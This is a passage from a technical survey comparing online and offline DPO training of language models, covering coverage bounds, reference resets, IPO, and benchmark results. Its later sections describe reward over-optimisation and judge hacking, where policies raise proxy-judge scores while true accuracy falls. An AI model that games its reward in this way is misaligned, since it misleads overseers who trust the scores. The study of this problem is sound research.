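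The stricter condition cannot realistically hold for long reasoning traces. If the tokens of a 2,000-token trace have a typical probability of 0.8 under the reference, the whole trace has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁴. Covering a policy that always writes this trace would require C to be about 10¹⁹⁴. Offline DPO can still work because language models generalise. Song and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, DPO can raise the probability of good answers that are missing from the data.

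Some methods also lower the coverage requirement without labelling new answers. Song and colleagues combined the DPO loss on fixed pairs with a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled samples, and this beat offline DPO on summarisation. The method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers they agree on. In a simplified setting, its guarantee depends on coverage of a single policy instead of all policies.

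### How much fresh samples can save

Earlier theory mostly treated coverage as fixed. Kim and colleagues analyse how it changes when the policy writes new pairs in each round. In their model, every answer has a fixed list of numerical features φ(x, y), and training adjusts a matching list of weights θ:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

The starting model π₀ is also the reference throughout. The target policy's weights θ* are within distance R of the starting weights, and the error ε is the distance between the learned weights and θ*.

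Coverage here compares how much the features of the target's answers vary with how much the sampling model's do. C is the smallest number such that, in every feature direction, the target's answers vary at most C times as much as the sampling model's. If the sampling model's answers hardly differ in some direction, its pairs provide little information about the weights in that direction. The theorem uses the largest value of C over all policies within distance R of the target.

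Leaving out constants, minor logarithmic factors and the number of features, the numbers of labelled pairs needed are:

- C/ε² for any learner that sees only the starting model's answers
- the larger of C·ln(R/ε) and R²/ε² for on-policy DPO

The offline figure is a worst-case lower bound, so no offline method can beat it on every problem, although some problems are easier. An illustrative case is R = 10 and C = 22,000, since C grows roughly as e^R in one of the worst cases Kim and colleagues construct.

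| Error ε | Starting model's answers only | On-policy DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 51,000 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 101,000 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million | 220 |
| 0.001 | 22 billion | 100 million | 220 |

Fresh samples save nothing at the largest error. At the two smallest errors, R²/ε² is the larger term for on-policy DPO, and the ratio of offline to on-policy samples settles at C/R², or 220. The exponential separation that Kim and colleagues describe applies only to the factor that multiplies C, which is ln(R/ε) for on-policy DPO and 1/ε² for offline DPO. The total saving is large only when C is much larger than R², which means the starting model covers the target badly.

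The proof works because each round samples from a better place than the last. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r of it. As r shrinks to 0, C(r) falls to 1. If the policy starts a round at distance r, its distance r′ at the end satisfies

r′² ≤ a · C(r)

where a is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. Suppose C(r) = e²ʳ, which is the paper's crudest bound, a = 0.001, and the policy starts at a distance of 4. The bounds after four rounds are 1.73, 0.18, 0.038 and 0.033. Coverage is nearly perfect by then, so further rounds hardly help and only a larger batch would reduce the error.

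If all four batches came from the starting model, the same formula would give a distance of 0.86. Reaching 0.033 that way would take about 2,800 batches. Fresh sampling also needs a minimum batch size. With batches a tenth as large, the bound after the first round would be 5.5, which is larger than the starting distance, so the proof would not guarantee progress.

Even with fresh sampling, poor coverage delays learning at the start. Kim and colleagues note that any method sampling from the starting model needs about C pairs before it can learn, much as a problem the policy never solves yields no verifier-labelled pairs. They suggest using larger batches early, when coverage is bad, and again at the end, when precision matters. They also prove that the dependence on C disappears if half of the samples come from a distribution designed to vary in every feature direction. Computing that distribution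 requires optimising over all possible answers, which is impractical for reasoning traces.

In a summarisation experiment, Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes over the first round's pairs. The on-policy model kept improving, while the model trained only on the first round's pairs levelled off and then got worse after its first pass. However, the on-policy run had five times as many distinct pairs, and the theorem compares learners by their total number of pairs. The experiment also did not measure coverage, which other researchers have tested on real data.

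### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on several conditions that real training meets only partly:

- **An exact labeller.** The labels must follow the true preferences. If they come from a flawed judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences instead.
- **Bradley-Terry preferences with bounded rewards.** Kim and colleagues take β to be about 1/R. If βR = 1, two answers can differ in reward by at most 2, so even the worst answer beats the best one at least 12% of the time.
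- **Linear softmax policies.** The features stay fixed and the target must be a policy that the model can represent. Otherwise the bound gains an extra error term. Language models change their features during training, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a model with limited parameters can express only some reward functions.
- **Large batches and complete optimisation.** Each round must have enough pairs and must reach the exact minimum of the DPO loss. This describes iterative DPO better than online DPO, which takes one gradient step on each batch.

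The constants are also large. At βR = 1, the bound for one round includes a factor of about 2,800 before it accounts for the number of features. The table therefore shows how the requirements grow, not how many pairs a real run needs.

The Bradley-Terry assumption can fail for learned judges even when their preferences contain no cycles. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this failure using sets of three answers. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each preference implies a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the judge should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the actual figure is 73%, no reward function fits all three preferences, and a larger model cannot fix the problem.

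### Why fresh samples might make no difference

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline training on the same fixed set of human preferences can give exactly the same result. Offline training fits the policy directly to the preferences. Online training fits a reward model to them, then uses that model to label fresh answers from the policy.

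The two routes lead to the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions. When training uses a reference model, the policy model must also be able to represent the best policy. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage. All of the reward model's information about what people prefer comes from the original preferences, so its labels on fresh answers cannot add any.

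This does not contradict the theorem of Kim and colleagues, in which every fresh label comes from an exact labeller and adds new information. A program that checks answers against a key also adds information each time it marks a new answer, but a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset does not.

But Swamy and colleagues still found a gap when they trained Pythia language models to summarise forum posts. They trained the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint on the same preferences. For the online run, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on that pair with the same settings as the offline run. This was one round of iterative DPO rather than sampling at every step. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online run's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across the dataset sizes tested.

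Both runs used the same loss and number of gradient steps, so neither explains the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online run barely improved its results, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. An online round also improved the offline DPO policy when all the preference data came from the starting model, so the benefit did not depend on a wide range of data.

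Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking is easier than generating. A reward model only has to recognise a good summary, which may take less data to learn than writing one. Training on its labels then limits the search to policies that are best for some fairly simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did.

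Two experiments tested the explanation by making generation almost as easy as checking. In the first, the task was to write a two-word summary, and an online round improved on offline DPO by only about 1 percentage point. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely a summary matches a human-written one. A perfect checker would need the human summary, and a model that had it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

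These results fit the explanation but do not establish it, because two other factors could shrink the gap. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and a reward model without access to the human-written summary may give poor labels under ROUGE-L.

When mathematics problems have an answer key, checking a solution is particularly easy compared with generating one. The verifier compares one final answer and needs no training, whereas a solution may take thousands of tokens. The explanation based on this gap therefore predicts a clear advantage for online training, as does the argument that fresh labels from an exact labeller add information.

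### Moving the reference

The theorem of Kim and colleagues keeps the reference fixed at the starting model. Many recipes replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round. An ideal round reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. With the latest policy π_t as the reference, that optimum is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Applying this T times from the starting model π₀ gives

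π_T(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β)

A single round with β/T in place of β would give the same policy as T rounds. Each round penalises movement only from the model it started with, so the effective penalty for moving away from the original model falls by a factor of T.

Suppose β = 1, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the starting model solves a problem 30% of the time, so its odds of success are 0.43. Each ideal round with a moving reference multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72. With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimum.

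| Ideal rounds | Success rate, moving reference | Success rate, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 54% |

The effect on variety depends on the reward. A verifier gives all correct answers the same reward, so they keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. In the limit, the ideal policy writes only traces the verifier accepts, including any false positives, in the same proportions as the starting model.

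A reward model gives graded scores, so the policy gradually concentrates on the highest-scoring answer. If β = 0.1 and two answers score 1.0 and 0.9, one round multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 2.7. Ten rounds multiply them by 22,000, even if the score difference is only reward model error.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out a case in which each answer is a single number. The reward falls with the squared distance from a correct value, and the policy writes numbers from a bell curve with initial variance σ₀². After t ideal rounds with a moving reference, both the distance of the policy's mean from the correct value and the variance of its answers have shrunk by the factor

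β / (β + 2tσ₀²)

With β = σ₀² = 1, the factor is 1/3 after one round and 1/21 after ten. The policy eventually writes the same correct number every time.

Kim, Bai and colleagues present this as evidence that online DPO works, because the policy reaches the correct value. Kim, Yun and colleagues consider the same compounding a flaw and advise against resetting the reference in on-policy DPO. They want training to reach the target policy set by the original model and β, which still gives some probability to lower-scoring answers. The two groups disagree about what training should achieve. If the reward is exactly what the developers want, letting the policy move further from the starting model does little harm, but if the reward model is flawed, keeping the policy close to the starting model limits how far it can exploit errors.

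Kim, Yun and colleagues tested the effect with REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward and resets the reference each round. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.8% after the first round to 43.8% after the third, then fell to 42.9% after the fifth. A version that subtracted part of the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.1%. The drop is in the predicted direction but is less than a point, and the REBEL run changed β between rounds. A fixed reference can have problems too, including a collapse in answer length in some online runs.

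### Labels that are always consistent

The 54% in the example holds if training fits a reward gap of 1, but under the Bradley-Terry model, a verifier's consistent labels imply an infinite gap.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one answer always beats the other, the best policy under the DPO loss gives the losing answer zero probability, however large β is. With either kind of reference, one ideal round of DPO on verifier labels would therefore target a success rate of 100% instead of 54%.

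Small datasets can cause the same problem when the true preferences are mixed. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three independent raters will all choose it 51% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also makes this point about finite data. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks certain.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the margin a finite target. Let h be the chosen answer's log-ratio to the reference minus the rejected answer's. The IPO loss for one pair is proportional to

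(h − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when the margin h is 5, and it rises if the margin grows further. If two answers start equally likely and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO pushes that probability towards 100% in both cases. In simulations with three answers, DPO converged at every β tested to the answer that beat the others, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when β was large.

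Real DPO runs stop long before the margin becomes infinite. If the gap between the implicit rewards is m, the loss scales the update by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.05 at m = 3. With a fixed reference, pairs that the policy already separates well have less and less effect. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns m to zero and the scaling factor to 0.5.

In the online mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the reference followed the policy at every step. The policy and reference are then identical at each update, so every pair has the same weight and β only scales the gradient. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p. The average gradient of log π(y|x) is ∇p/p over its correct answers and −∇p/(1 − p) over its wrong ones. DPO raises the first and lowers the second, so the average direction of the update for a usable pair is

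∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇ log [p/(1 − p)]

This is the direction that increases the log-odds of a correct answer fastest. The loss no longer keeps the policy near the starting model, so the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far it moves. Fresh sampling slows this movement, because problems the model has mastered stop producing pairs.

Verifiers also fall outside the theorems because they label answers consistently. Song and colleagues assume bounded rewards, and Wills and colleagues assume that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. In Kim, Yun and colleagues' theorem, an infinite reward gap would put the target at an infinite distance from the start. Even nearly consistent labels weaken the bound, which includes a factor of at least the square of the odds that the better answer wins. If it wins 99% of the time, the factor is at least 9,800, and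 at 99.9% it is at least about a million.

Despite these large factors, reliable labels need not make learning harder in practice. Much of the 1/ε² sample requirement comes from averaging out random labels, and a verifier's labels are not random. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that, for methods such as REBEL that fit exact reward differences, the error falls in proportion to 1/n for n samples per round, compared with 1/√n for on-policy DPO. The faster rate holds with a fixed reference or a suitable correction to the reward. A verifier's rewards of 0 and 1 are finite and exact, so they fit the assumptions of this theorem better than verifier labels fit those of the DPO theorem.

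## Experiments with a known true judge

Human raters cannot grade every checkpoint of every training run, so it is hard to tell whether a rising reward reflects better answers. Some experiments avoid this problem by using a model as the true judge, so that the answers it ranks higher are better by definition. Researchers can then measure true quality as often as they like and see when training against an imperfect judge stops helping.

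### How the design works

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known version in 2023, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. A large model, called the gold model, labels pairs of answers.
2. Training sees only an imperfect stand-in for the gold model. In online training this is a smaller proxy model trained on the gold labels. In offline DPO it is the limited set of labelled pairs.
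3. At intervals, the gold model grades new answers from the policy, and the researchers estimate the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model.
4. They plot the gold model's grade against the KL divergence.

Using KL divergence instead of training steps puts runs with different learning rates and values of β on one scale. If one method's curve is higher at the same KL, that method gained more quality for the same drift. This comparison leaves out the extra work online training does to sample and label answers.

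The design can show that training against a stand-in eventually harms quality as measured by the gold model, but not that people would also judge the outputs to be worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of models as its reference in medicine and science, and calls it "a stronger reference, not ground truth". The panel's members agree with human graders about as much as human graders agree with each other.

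*Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that a fixed bias in the gold judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it could not make the curve fall while the proxy's score rises. But a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could produce that pattern. The gold and proxy models may also make the same errors, especially if they belong to the same model family, and the plot would not reveal them.

The design is most informative about learned judges, because a verifier with a correct answer key leaves the policy only false-positive traces to exploit.

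### The same loss, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the design to four datasets in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. One contains summaries of forum posts, and the other three contain chat answers compared for helpfulness, harmlessness and general preference, respectively. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on the human preferences and used it to relabel all the pairs.

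Online and offline training then started from the same relabelled pairs. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on them. The online runs first trained a proxy model of the same size on them, and the proxy labelled new pairs from the current policy at every step. Both used the IPO loss, which sets a finite target for the margin between the two answers. Tang and colleagues expected similar results with DPO because they had earlier found that the two losses gave similar trade-offs between quality and KL.

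Quality was measured by each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The opponent was a policy trained online with labels from the gold model. On all four datasets, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL increased, for both online and offline training. Online training generally had a higher win rate at equal KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The difference in peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

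The tuning favoured the offline runs because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but used one set of hyperparameters online. They used only prompts from the training set, so the experiment does not measure how well either method works on new prompts.

Online training still over-optimised because the proxy labelled the policy's latest answers less accurately as they moved away from the pairs the proxy had learned from. The result also depends on which answers the proxy misjudges. In simulations, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested this by distorting a known true reward in different ways. When the errors affected the best answers, the win rate looked acceptable at small KL but collapsed at larger KL. The win rate still came close to the optimum at moderate KL when the proxy ranked only the top 10% correctly and misgraded most of the rest.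 A policy that has moved far from its start writes mostly answers that the proxy scores highly, so errors among those answers matter most.

### Five explanations for the gap

The online advantage is surprising because the proxy was trained only on pairs that the offline runs also used. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations.

Online training might do better than offline training because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the general chat dataset, where it came close to the online results. On most datasets, therefore, a wide range of answers was not enough, and the policy also had to see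 each pair at about the stage of training when it would have written those answers.

A little shuffling did not hurt performance, which dropped only when the order became much more random. This suggests that the samples can be slightly out of date, as they are in semi-online DPO.

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training does worse than online training because the offline answers are poor. They replaced those answers with pairs written by the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and used the gold model to label the new pairs. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, and the win rate stayed low. In theory, the best policy under the IPO loss should improve on the policy that wrote the data, but this result assumes the data could contain any possible answer. The final online policy wrote only a narrow range of answers.

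**Classification accuracy.** A policy can classify pairs by picking the answer with the higher implicit reward. The proxy model might have an advantage if it classifies pairs more accurately than an offline policy. Tang and colleagues confirmed that it does, with the proxies reaching about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data and the offline policies peaking at about 70%.

But better classification did not go with better answers. The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, even though they classified slightly less than half of the original pairs correctly. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy and win rate had little correlation. An offline policy can separate a pair by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as it lowers the rejected one's more, and this does not directly teach it to write better answers. In online training, the pairs change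 with the policy, so the policy never trains on one fixed set long enough to classify it well.

The proxy models in this experiment saw both answers at once, which may have made classification easier. Swamy and colleagues trained reward models that scored one answer at a time, and these still classified pairs better than DPO policies did. Accuracy fell when the score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, as it is in a policy, and fell again when the researchers added DPO's reference model. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers used each one to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

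**The loss function.** To test whether the gap comes from losses that push one answer up and the other down, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winning answer of each pair. Online training still beat offline training, except on the general chat dataset. But with this loss, shuffled online pairs gave nearly the same results as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap than it does with IPO.

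Larger policies might not need fresh samples. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. Offline training on the shuffled online pairs came closer to the best online results on two of the three datasets tested. Ordinary offline training narrowed the gap more slowly, and it is unclear whether it would close it at larger sizes.

None of the five explanations accounts for the whole gap. In a final test, Tang and colleagues varied which policies generated the offline pairs. Pairs with one answer from the starting model and one from an early online checkpoint worked much better than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint. A bigger difference in quality within each pair did not help by itself. Results were best when at least one answer was close to what the policy would generate at the start of training.

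An experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o, the true judge, labelled pairs of summaries from the starting model and later graded the trained policies. One online round from the starting model did about as well as offline DPO. Both trained on the starting model's own summaries, so the online round's data was no fresher. The improvement described earlier appeared only after offline DPO had changed the policy.

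### Over-optimisation in offline training

Rafailov and colleagues, whose offline DPO runs first improved and then got worse as KL grew, also tested IPO and SLiC in their over-optimisation study. SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, using the same seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

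This is a looser version of the design because human raters labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 graded the results. Part of any decline could come from differences between GPT-4's preferences and the raters'.

All three losses gave the same hump-shaped curve. The decline after the peak was weakest with IPO, and the largest model showed little or none under that loss. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference at the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately. At a small β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after a quarter of the data, before they had seen any pair twice, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain the decline.

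With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models were better at both classifying pairs and writing summaries. Choosing a checkpoint by loss or accuracy could therefore miss the peak win rate, and finding it requires a judge to grade the model's answers.

### A formula for the hump

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for reinforcement learning:

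R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the gain in true quality, though Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's win rate in its place. α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the β set in DPO. The gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which means KL is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value there.

Suppose α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

| KL divergence | d | Gain R(d) |
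|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0 |

A policy at a KL of 25 is no better than one at a KL of 1, although training has moved it much further. Most of the gain comes early, so stopping somewhat before the peak loses little of it.

The formula had about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore give stronger support for a curve that rises and then falls with d than for the logarithmic form.

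The square root also has a theoretical basis. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a perfect judge picks the best of N answers. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from the original model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 100 that is 3.6, and the average gain is about 2.5σ. No policy at that KL could gain more than σ√(2 × 3.6), or 2.7σ. This maximum grows with the square root of the KL, so doubling it requires four times the KL.

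Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended this limit to judges that learn from a finite number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the gain satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from how far the policy may move, and the second from how many answers the comparisons provide information about. Once K exceeds the second limit, moving the policy further cannot raise the maximum gain and may let it exploit errors in the proxy.

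If p = 0.001 and M = 300,000, the second limit is 6.4 and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 8.7 and the maximum gain to 4.2σ, so extra data bring sharply diminishing returns.

The bound applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, including those without a separate reward model. It assumes the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers' true quality. Offline data can meet this condition, but an online policy whose answers depend on earlier labels does not. New labels from a true judge also increase M during training, but labels from a fixed proxy do not.

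Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the peak true gain at each value of M. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the average peak gain, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so they do not show that DPO reaches the predicted gains.

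### Why DPO can over-optimise without a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a policy can find answers that a separate reward model wrongly scores highly. Offline DPO has no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training, but its implicit reward still assigns a value to every possible answer, including those that appear in no training pair.

The DPO loss can stay the same while probability moves to answers that nobody has judged, as the three-answer example in the discussion of coverage showed. Rafailov and colleagues add that when the data contain contradictory labels, infinitely many policies can reach the lowest loss, and some put almost all their probability on these unjudged answers.

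One experiment used a small artificial task to test whether training moves probability to unseen answers. A policy made three choices in a row, with three options each time, giving 27 possible sequences. It first learned from three demonstrations and then trained on a single preference pair. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, substantial probability moved to sequences outside the data, while the sequences in the pair often became less likely. Results varied between repeated runs, which is expected if the loss has many equally good solutions.

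A second explanation concerns individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues show that a DPO policy can be read as estimating the value of each partial answer from the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that never appear in the data:

value = β log Σ π_ref(token) · exp(value after token / β)

A partial answer's estimated value is close to the average of its next tokens' values when β is large, and close to the highest of them when β is small. Suppose ten next tokens are equally likely under the reference and all have a true value of 0, but the model wrongly gives one unseen token a value of 1. The estimated value is then 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.1. The mistake has much more influence when β is small, which fits the earlier decline in loosely constrained runs. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not isolate its effect in the language models.

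Small models also relied more on simple features of the data, especially answer length. A length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation.

Online DPO reduces the problem of unseen answers because the policy keeps sampling the answers it has made more likely. If a bad answer becomes more likely, it can appear in a later pair, and training can then correct the shift, but only if the judge gives the answer a low mark.

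### Evidence on reasoning traces

The studies by Tang and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues tested older models on summarisation and chat, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. Experiments with newer models still show the same kind of decline. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against 1.7-billion-parameter judges earned very high scores from those judges, but their scores from a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, eventually fell. When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores peaked higher and declined less, though the decline still occurred.

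No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to use this design to compare online and offline DPO on reasoning traces. The nearest work uses GRPO, and the online advantage at equal KL remains untested for reasoning.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges were language models that graded each solution without seeing the correct answer, while Wang used the answer key to track true accuracy. Wang measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token. No combination improved by more than 4 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell under the weaker judges even though the judges accepted more and more answers. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, the larger model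 gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one had no clear gain.

Accuracy on the training rollouts, by contrast, rose and then fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, much like the older hump-shaped curves. Wang checked four of these combinations after 50 steps and found that most of the rise came from the samples concentrating on answers the model already favoured. For the larger policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 23 points at temperature 1 but by only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, which is within the margin of error.

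The early part of a hump can therefore reflect more consistent sampling instead of new problem-solving ability. The same effect may have contributed to the early gains in Rafailov and colleagues' study, which also sampled answers at temperature 1. A comparison of online and offline DPO on reasoning would need to report both greedy and sampled accuracy.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) found no improvement at its three early checkpoints on a legal reasoning task. Between steps 15 and 45 of GRPO training, KL divergence and proxy reward both rose, while true accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. These figures are imprecise because the test set had only 84 questions, but on a larger set of 320, accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points by the end of training.

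## Head-to-head training runs on mathematics

Training methods are easier to compare on mathematics problems with an answer key than they were in the summarisation experiments, because the same program can label the training answers and grade the finished model. Several teams have used such problems to compare fresh pairs with fixed ones, and online DPO with reinforcement learning. Their models, data and budgets differ, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than those across experiments.

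### Four rounds on grade-school problems

Pang and colleagues raised the GSM8K score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 55.6% to 81.6% over four rounds of training, a large gain at the time.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Imitating the human solutions | 63.5 |
| Imitating the model's own correct solutions | 65.2 |
| The same, with twice the data | 66.9 |
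| One round of DPO with an added likelihood term | 73.1 |
| One round, with twice the pairs | 74.8 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 |
| Three rounds | 81.1 |
| Four rounds | 81.6 |

Imitating correct solutions scored about 8 points lower than the first round of DPO, which also uses wrong solutions. But DPO on the same pairs without the likelihood term reached only 61.8%, so using the wrong solutions helped only when combined with that term.

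Two rounds of training scored 3.2 points higher than one round with twice as many pairs. Pang and colleagues conclude that updating the model between rounds helps, beyond the effect of more data. The comparison supports this, but other explanations are possible. They doubled the one-round data by making 20 pairs per problem instead of ten from the same sampled solutions, whereas the second round required about 225,000 new ones. The two-round model therefore learned from twice as many distinct solutions. It also had a new reference model and a second training run of up to 5,000 steps.

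The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A difference of 3.2 points is probably real, but the half-point gain in the fourth round could easily be due to chance. Pang and colleagues suggest that scores may have levelled off because every round used the same training problems.

They tuned the main settings during the first round and chose checkpoints on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, so the test scores did not influence the choice. The method also raised accuracy on harder material, from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH and from 77.8% to 86.7% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

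### Refreshing the samples during a run

The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues isolates the effect of fresh samples much better. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on NuminaMath problems with verifier labels. They tested each model on Math500 (500 problems from MATH), 1,980 held-out NuminaMath problems, and AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The figures in brackets are their standard errors.

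| Training | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AMC23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

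Offline DPO improved scores roughly half as much as online DPO. On Math500, for example, it gained 6.3 points, compared with 11.3 for online DPO. The starting model itself wrote the offline pairs, and both runs used the same verifier, loss, β and learning rate. The main difference was whether the generator received new weights during training.

The other difference was the reference model, which stayed fixed in the offline run and moved with the generator in the semi-online and online runs. A moving reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, so some of the gap may come from a looser constraint. Separating the two effects would require an offline run with a moving reference and a stable online run with a fixed one. The second is difficult because answer length tended to collapse on these problems when online DPO used a fixed reference.

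The instruction-following runs all used a fixed reference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, the starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.3%. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2% and online DPO to 83.1%. Fresh samples can therefore bring a large gain even with a fixed reference, at least when a reward model supplies the labels. The gain may be larger or smaller in mathematics.

Those gains did not transfer between tasks. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, and accuracy was 33.3% after training on mathematics and then on chat. Training on both at once gave 57.3% accuracy.

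### Reading the error bars

AMC23 is of little use for comparing these methods, because its reported standard errors are larger than the gap between online and offline DPO. On the larger sets, online DPO leads offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 (about 2.5 times the combined standard error) and by 3.2 points on NuminaMath (about four times). The differences among the semi-online runs, online DPO and GRPO are mostly too small to rank them.

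These calculations may understate the precision of the scores. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged 50 sampled solutions per problem. AMC23 has 40 problems, so the sampling error of its average cannot exceed about 1.1 points, yet the table gives 4.3 to 7.0. Those figures probably describe the spread between single passes through the test. But they do not include the variation between repeated training runs, which could be larger than the sampling error, so a second run with another random seed might change the order of the four best methods.

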